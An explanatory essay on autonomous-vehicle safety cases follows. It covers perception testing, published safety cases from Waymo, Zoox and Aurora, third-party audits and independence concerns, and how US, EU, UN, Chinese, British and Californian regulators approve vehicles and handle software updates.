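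Perception is one of the hardest parts to test in simulation. Two interviewees said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator can therefore be good enough to test whether the planner stops for a fire engine, but not to test whether the perception system detects it.

Another problem, one interviewee explained, is that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. A developer that had run its 30,000 encounters on the original network would need to show that the converted network gives the same results, or run the encounters again on the converted network.

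A system tester in China described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that engineers can't reproduce under identical conditions. None of the interviewees had an effective general solution. This complicates a safety case, because a developer needs to reproduce a failure to demonstrate a fix.

Companies use several methods to decide when they have tested enough. One interviewee judged results against requirements set before the tests began. Another described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the limit was unclear, and two said that time and resources affect how much testing gets done. One used formal diagrams of the safety argument but said it was still hard to define "safe enough" at the top of the diagram.

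The interviewees knew of no generally effective way to set that criterion or to justify the safety of complex learned systems. Song and colleagues relied on the interviewees' descriptions and did not inspect any test records.

A larger survey points to similar gaps. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 100 complete responses to a 107-question survey. They kept 90 of the 206 replies to their 5,200 emails and added ten from a pilot group. Of the respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, so the sample is less industrial than the title might suggest.

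Of the 100 respondents, 79% rated their own methods for testing perception positively, and only 2% disagreed that those methods met requirements. The follow-up responses were less favourable, with about 59% of them mentioning too little variety in rare and extreme cases, 51% the gap between simulation and reality, and 30% a lack of comprehensive criteria. These percentages fit a total of 73 responses, but the paper gives the number of people in the follow-up as 27, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

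One respondent complained that tests of the whole system show the outcome, but make it hard to find which part went wrong. This applies directly to the emergency-vehicle claim. Another pointed out that a system can achieve a low collision rate by constantly braking hard, which may cause rear-end collisions. A safety case with a claim about missed detections therefore also needs one about false detections.

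### Which developers have published a safety case

Developers have published a lot about how they build safety cases, but much less of the evidence in them. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) introduced the company's method. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) announced a paper on the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for a new deployment, and who makes that decision.

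Zoox published its framework in August 2026, as it began to charge passengers in Las Vegas. The framework's main measure is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, with the risks from software, vehicle and operations added together. Before any safety-relevant change, the estimate must meet a target based on human crash data for similar roads.

To test perception, Zoox uses closed courses to stage scenes that are difficult to simulate and rare in driving logs. A second software system with its own perception checks each planned path and can intervene. This should reduce the risk from a missed detection, provided the two systems don't miss the same objects.

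Waymo drove millions of supervised miles before it removed the driver. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver can't supervise it in the same way. Zoox instead relies more on analysis and simulation, and tests its software in converted ordinary vehicles with human drivers. Results from those vehicles apply to the robotaxi only to the extent that their sensors have a similar view and they respond similarly.

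Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president responsible for system design, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving had given the company "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction". That confidence is plausible for collisions. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, which is enough for a rough comparison. But they would be in only about 0.07 fatal crashes at the rate Teoh and colleagues found, so Zoox's estimate for deaths still depends almost entirely on its model.

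Zoox has published its safety method, but not enough information for readers to check whether its robotaxis meet its safety target. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but doesn't define "significantly" or give the figure its fleet currently achieves.

The truck developer Aurora has organised its safety report around a safety case framework. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* says the report is 75 pages long and that Aurora considered completing the safety case a critical step before driverless operation. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* says the company credits its AI design, which lets engineers examine the system's decisions, with helping it finish the case. This design may be an advantage over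 a single end-to-end network, given the trouble that Song and colleagues' interviewees had with learned systems.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, includes a section on its safety case in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026). Outsiders can use published summaries like these to criticise a company's reasoning, but they can't use them to recount the 30,000 encounters.

### What the auditors saw

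The most prominent outside audit is of Waymo, which announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the process. They also interviewed staff to check that the policies were followed.

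TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme followed guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on how to structure safety arguments. The auditors also spent several days watching the remote assistance operation.

Waymo's announcement of the safety case audit doesn't mention any test of the car. The audit is therefore good evidence that Waymo has an orderly process, but it doesn't establish that any particular claim is true. A month later, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because of how they behaved around stopped school buses. The recall doesn't contradict the audit, which assessed Waymo's process rather than the cars' driving.

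An earlier TÜV SÜD review of Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews came closer to testing the emergency-vehicle claim, because the auditor saw the car drive. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) quotes the finding that TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. But a demonstration on a closed course can't support a miss rate of one in 10,000.

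Torc, a developer of driverless trucks, also says it uses a third party to check that its safety case is complete and rigorous. Axios notes that Zoox's published framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and isn't an independent certification.

Even specialists can find it hard to learn what safety cases exist. In October 2025, someone on a mailing list for safety engineers asked whether Waymo had a public safety case that outsiders had verified. In *Waymo cars coming to London*, Ladkin (2025) replied "I don't know" and guessed that there would be separate cases for California, Arizona and London.

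To check the emergency-vehicle claim itself, an auditor would need the recordings of the encounters. If the developer had wrongly marked 1% of them as successful detections, an auditor who examined 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This would expose careless work, but the claim allows only one miss in 10,000, so the auditor would have to check nearly all the recordings to confirm it. Staging some encounters that the developer hadn't seen beforehand would also help.

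The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, wants approval to include an audit of the safety case. One item on its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) is whether "competent and qualified independent auditors" have passed the safety case.

### Koopman's objections

Koopman's strongest criticism is that the people who sign the safety case can face pressure to approve it. In *Independence and Safety*, he describes an assessor who reports to the head of engineering. The head of engineering will get a large bonus if the launch is on time and will fire the assessor for refusing to approve it. Everyone above them, including the chief executive, faces similar pressure from investors. Koopman accepts that this case is extreme but says a small part of that pressure would probably be enough to corrupt a review.

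ISO 26262 sets levels of independence for reviewers. At the lowest levels, the reviewer only has to be a different person from the author, and at the highest the reviewer must come from a different department. Koopman considers this inadequate, because two departments can share a boss, and a reviewer with valuable stock options has a reason to approve the work even if nobody tells them to. UL 4600 goes further by requiring reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and show that they are competent.

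An outside reviewer isn't necessarily independent. A consultancy that helped a company prepare for an assessment would be checking its own work if it also carried out the assessment. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company paying it can choose another one next time, although an auditor with many clients has a reputation to lose.

Koopman helped write UL 4600 and has a professional interest in companies using it, but his argument doesn't depend on that standard. The developers' main answer to his argument is that unsafe products are bad business. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that his company has to be safe because neither the public nor its customers will accept anything else.

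That is true over many years and thousands of trucks, but it is less convincing for a company with a small fleet and a funding deadline. A system that would cause one death per 10 million miles, roughly five times the human rate of involvement in fatal crashes, has about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death, so executives could collect their bonuses well before the company faced any market penalty.

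Second, Koopman objects to judging safety by a single total. He and Widen argue that an acceptable system must also avoid negligent driving, follow industry standards and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people, including 10 pedestrians, and robotaxis covering the same distance injure 50, including 20 pedestrians. The robotaxis would halve total injuries but shift risk onto pedestrians, whose injuries would double.

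Zoox concedes that a measure of severity and likelihood isn't sufficient for rare situations. Its framework includes a separate set of simulated tests, many involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver. The company also tracks near misses and traffic violations. Whether these checks are enough depends on the thresholds, which outsiders can't see.

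In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman also argues that the industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, sets the bar too low. He compares it to calling food non-toxic when people want something edible. Waymo uses this definition in its safety case and describes it as the current one in industry and regulation. That description is correct but doesn't answer Koopman's objection.

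### Writing a case for a decision already made

Safety engineers have long worried that a team whose job is to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In a 2014 exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one of them described a related danger, that readers may accept a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it, without checking whether it proves its claim.

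Koopman's account of launch pressure explains how this could happen at a robotaxi company. If managers have already announced a date, the easiest way to finish the safety case is to weaken a claim or accept less evidence. He noted in *Tesla Robotaxi Deployment in Austin* that Tesla had chosen a launch date before its answers to NHTSA's questions were due. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer in March 2025 that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

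Aurora's launch could support either view. In January 2025, Beuse wrote in *Aurora Informational Report* that the company was closing the "few remaining claims" in its safety case and would "soon" be able to deliver its product. The case was still unfinished, and Aurora evidently already expected to launch. But a team that has closed most of its claims can reasonably predict that it will close the rest, and the company treated finishing the case as a condition for launching.

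Developers reply that they set the conditions before they see the results. According to Victor's slides, before each Waymo software release, staff from several departments compare performance with preset targets and make a recommendation to a safety board. Waymo also says it designed its safety case to limit confirmation bias. Zoox applies its target to every safety-relevant software release, hardware change and operating procedure, and says it may restrict or ground the fleet if a new risk appears.

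Fixed targets are a good defence if nobody can relax them later. Koopman suggests asking whether a company's independent reviewers can veto a release, and whether they put their opinions in writing. He also argues that a company should launch only after a positive independent assessment. Managers who want to meet a launch date would then have to satisfy the assessor, provided they couldn't replace one who refused.

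Waymo and Zoox could do much to show that their reviews can stop a release by publishing how many proposed releases the reviews had rejected or delayed, and which safety claims had failed. Fifty approvals in a row might mean that the software was excellent every time, but outsiders would have good reason to ask whether the review could reject a release. A few rejections shortly before an announced launch would be much better evidence that the review could still change the decision.

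## What regulators check before and after sale

Koopman wants companies to launch only after a positive independent assessment, but US law doesn't require one. The maker certifies that its car meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator intervenes later if it doubts the certification. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a system known as type approval. This lets someone outside the company test the car's perception before customers rely on it, although authorities differ in how much they test.

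### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. Manufacturers check their own cars against these standards and certify the cars themselves. The main legal limit is that a company may not certify a car if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or materially misleading (Centrum.cz, *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, 2026).

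After the sale, NHTSA depends heavily on crash reports, so it usually finds faults after they have caused a crash. The agency's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 alleged crashes with automated driving and 787 with driver assistance that companies reported between June and December 2025. By July 2026, NHTSA's contact with the companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

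None of the standards now in force sets a minimum for how well an automated car must detect pedestrians or stopped trucks, so a robotaxi could in principle meet all of them with its forward cameras disconnected.

### Zoox asks for an exemption

Zoox certified its robotaxi in 2022, although it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years before the company changed course. In a letter to the agency, Zoox said it had certified the vehicles in good faith but acknowledged NHTSA's position that hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors were required. In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox operate the vehicles for demonstrations. According to Centrum.cz, the company had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance. NHTSA's conditions barred it from charging for rides.

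Zoox needed a commercial exemption to charge passengers, and the law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year. The company argued that complying with every standard would prevent it from deploying a vehicle that was at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA agreed and exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years from 31 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

| Standard | Subject | Main purpose |
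|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | A human driver's view |
| 104 | Windscreen wipers and washers | A human driver's view |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Lighting the road and making the car visible |
| 111 | Rear visibility | A human driver's view |
| 135 | Brakes | Stopping, including the driver's brake control |
| 201 | Impacts inside the cabin | Protection in a crash |
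| 205 | Windows | View through the glass, and fewer injuries if it breaks |
| 208 | Occupant protection | Protection in a crash |

Half of these standards concern a human driver's perception. Waiving the wiper rule makes sense for a car that nobody drives, since it doesn't need a clean windscreen to detect a pedestrian. It may need a clean camera lens, but no federal standard yet requires the maker to keep the lens clean or to show what the software detects in rain.

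NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that the Zoox exceeds the performance the waived rules would require, but that the agency still wants "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". The waived standards do not cover faults like the one behind Zoox's smoke recall, which the company had decided on three weeks earlier.

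NHTSA oversees the software by setting conditions on its use. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and publish maps of where it operates. A separate operational authorisation sets the terms under which the vehicles may drive. NHTSA can widen those terms as the software improves, tighten them, or withdraw the exemption. These powers give the agency much more control than it has over an ordinary car, but it still learns about many perception failures only when Zoox reports them.

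### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Tesla began charging for rides in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026 without asking for an exemption from federal safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification of the car depended on its decision that some standards were "inapplicable". Stan (2026), in *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it*, points out that self-certification is the normal procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. The dispute is over whether a manufacturer can self-certify a car that lacks controls the standards describe.

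The brake standard is the one Tesla will find hardest to explain how the Cybercab meets. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) quotes its requirement that the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab normally lacks. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, about turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and about whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted and then removed such controls, it may have broken the ban on disabling required safety equipment.

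Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety says there is no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Tesla's best argument is probably that a pedal doesn't make a driverless car safer if nobody can use it. NHTSA seems to accept this as policy. In June 2026 it proposed separate brake requirements for vehicles without manual controls. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to drop the requirement for manual lighting controls in these vehicles.

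But these proposals also weaken Tesla's argument that the old standards don't cover cars like the Cybercab. If that were true, NHTSA would have had less reason to rewrite the standards. Tesla could reply that the agency presents some of the changes as clarifications. NHTSA says "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes the work.

The outcome matters commercially because self-certified cars have no production cap. An exemption would have covered the estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, but Tesla wants to build far more than the 2,500 a year that an exemption allows.

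Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's 21 questions and got until 30 October. It answered on time and wants its answer kept confidential. UA.News reported in early November that NHTSA had not yet found that the Cybercab broke any standard. The dispute could go to court, or new rules could make much of it irrelevant. NHTSA also plans a rule that would let its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles already built, which might give Tesla another way to resolve the dispute.

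The public won't learn much about the Cybercab's perception, whichever side wins. Tesla could lose solely because the car is missing a pedal, and a finding in its favour would not show that the car detects stopped trucks.

The early crash reports don't show this either. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) counts eight Cybercab crashes in NHTSA's data of 16 November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin traveling under 5 mph, and nobody was injured. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, including one traveling at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Soha takes these crashes as a sign that high speed is the main technical obstacle, but eight crashes without mileage figures are not enough evidence for that, and Tesla redacted the narratives of the four crashes with supervising drivers.

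### The first US rules about detection

One US standard tests perception as part of the whole car. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, Standard 127, requires new cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, with pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness. Makers would still certify their own cars, but NHTSA could buy one and repeat the tests.

The rule was due to apply to large carmakers from September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed moving this to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes Morrison's reason, that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Most 2026 models have done well in the insurers' crash-prevention test, but failing a federal standard is more serious because it bars a car from sale, while a poor rating does not. Land Line reports that NHTSA feared makers might be unable to certify some cars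 in time.

NHTSA did not begin work on performance requirements for automated driving as a whole until March 2026. Morrison expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029.

US law may push these standards towards simple track tests, because a federal standard has to be objective enough for makers to tell for themselves whether a car complies. "Stop for this dummy from 40 mph" meets that condition, but "present a convincing safety case" probably doesn't, because two competent reviewers could disagree about the same document. Regulators could enforce a fixed set of dummies and speeds, but makers could tune their software to it, as they can for consumer ratings.

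The SELF DRIVE Act, a draft bill that a House committee took up in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year, so more cars would depend on how carefully NHTSA read the documents.

### What European authorities examine first

Under EU Regulation 2018/858, a maker submits documents and sample vehicles to a national authority. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, checks the vehicles against detailed rules. Once one country has approved a vehicle type, other EU countries normally accept it.

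The main rules for driver assistance are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. Many of its requirements concern the driver. The car has to check that the driver is paying attention, give escalating warnings and respond safely if the driver doesn't react. The regulation also covers the system's own driving. Before approval, the maker has to explain its safety analysis to the authority, which then has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must monitor the cars in use and report safety-critical events.

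So under Regulation 171, someone outside the company tests perception by watching whether the car responds to other road users. The tests can reveal a glaring weakness but can't establish a low failure rate. For example, a car that passed 20 comparable runs could still fail in up to 14% of such situations, by the same calculation as for the three passes in the car park. The regulation doesn't set a maximum miss rate for the detector.

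Much depends on how an authority does its work, as Tesla's application to the Dutch authority, RDW, shows. Tesla said in November 2025 that it was seeking approval for FSD partly under Regulation 171 and partly under Article 39 of the EU regulation. Article 39 allows approval of new technology that existing rules don't cover, if the maker can show that it is at least as safe. The approval at first applies only in the country that grants it, but other countries can choose to accept it.

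The remote monitoring that RDW proposed for some tests would still let an inspector confirm that a test took place as described. But if Tesla chooses the road, the weather and the time of day, the inspector may never see a test in low sun, a condition NHTSA is investigating. An authority that accepts company reports alone, as Tesla urged RDW to do, comes close to letting the company certify itself.

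Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers cars that drive without supervision, the approval authority audits the maker's procedures for finding and controlling safety risks. It also reviews the maker's argument that the car is safe, checks whether the maker's simulator is credible, and tests the car in traffic scenarios. Once the cars are in service, the maker must report on their safety.

The regulation also gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. A maker can register at most 1,500 such vehicles of one model a year in the EU, according to Soha. Even if all 1,500 drove day and night, they would need more than two years to reach 30 million hours. The authority therefore has to judge whether a vehicle meets the target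 mainly from analysis and simulation.

The cap at least limits the harm from a wrong judgment. It is also far below the output Tesla wants, which Soha reports is a million Cybercabs a year from its German factory starting in 2029.

### The UN's global regulation

On 24 June 2026, UN member countries adopted a global regulation on automated driving and a matching one for countries that use type approval. The United States, China, Japan and European countries voted in favour. NHTSA describes it as the first global framework for driverless vehicles.

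The draft NHTSA sought comments on required a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment, and it also covered the maker's own test environment. NHTSA's summary doesn't mention an audit, but the UN's earlier guidelines for assessing automated vehicles include one, along with track and road tests. Makers in type-approval countries can therefore expect an authority to examine their procedures as well as the car.

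The vote doesn't change what Tesla or Zoox must do in the United States. Under the agreement behind the global regulation, a country that votes in favour has to consider the regulation in its own rulemaking but doesn't have to adopt it. If NHTSA adopts it, the agency will have to rewrite the requirement for a valid safety case in objective terms, as US law requires.

### China, Britain and California

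China requires government approval before a car is sold, and it is extending that approval to cover how driver assistance behaves. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would apply to new models from January 2027. The draft combines track tests, road tests and checks on driver monitoring. Unlike Dongchedi, the government could repeat each scenario under fixed conditions.

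Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised car to drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Its safety must at least match that of careful and competent human drivers, a standard that is stricter than the human average used in Waymo's crash comparisons and much harder to measure. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

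California decides who may run driverless cars on its roads, though it can't replace federal vehicle safety standards with its own. Under the revised rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025, developers would have to submit a safety case, and driverless heavy trucks could operate in the state. A separate state law lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the department from July 2026. These reports would include violations that crash rates leave out, such as passing a stopped school bus.

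### When the software changes

Like a test result, an approval can go out of date when the maker updates the software. Each regime deals with this differently:

| Regime | Treatment of a software update |
|---|---|
| US self-certification | No prior approval; NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall |
| Zoox's US exemption | NHTSA can change the operating terms as the software changes |
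| EU and other countries using UN rules | The maker assesses the update and must return to the authority if it affects the approval |
| China | The maker files updates with the government; those for automated driving at Level 3 and above need approval |
| Britain | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation |
| California | The state must approve certain changes, such as a larger operating domain |

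The European procedure comes from UN Regulation 156. An authority first checks that the maker has a reliable process for managing updates, then leaves the maker to decide whether each update affects anything the authority approved. A higher top speed clearly would, but a retrained detector is harder to classify, because the car can keep the same speeds, warnings and operating domain but become worse at recognising motorcycles. A maker that compared the two versions only on average accuracy might not notice the decline.

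Repeating every test after every update would be slow, and could leave customers driving with a known fault while they waited for the fix. An authority could instead keep a set of staged scenes secret and run some of them on each major version. It could also ask which objects the old and new versions each missed on the same recordings, broken down by weather and type of object. These checks would require RDW to look more closely at updates than it wanted to when it reviewed FSD.

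In 2024, Tesla released an update that made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable. Tesla did not need prior approval to do this in the United States, and NHTSA was still asking for the reasons in July 2026. Under Regulation 171, the authority's approval covers warnings to the driver, so Tesla would presumably have had to explain the change before releasing it.
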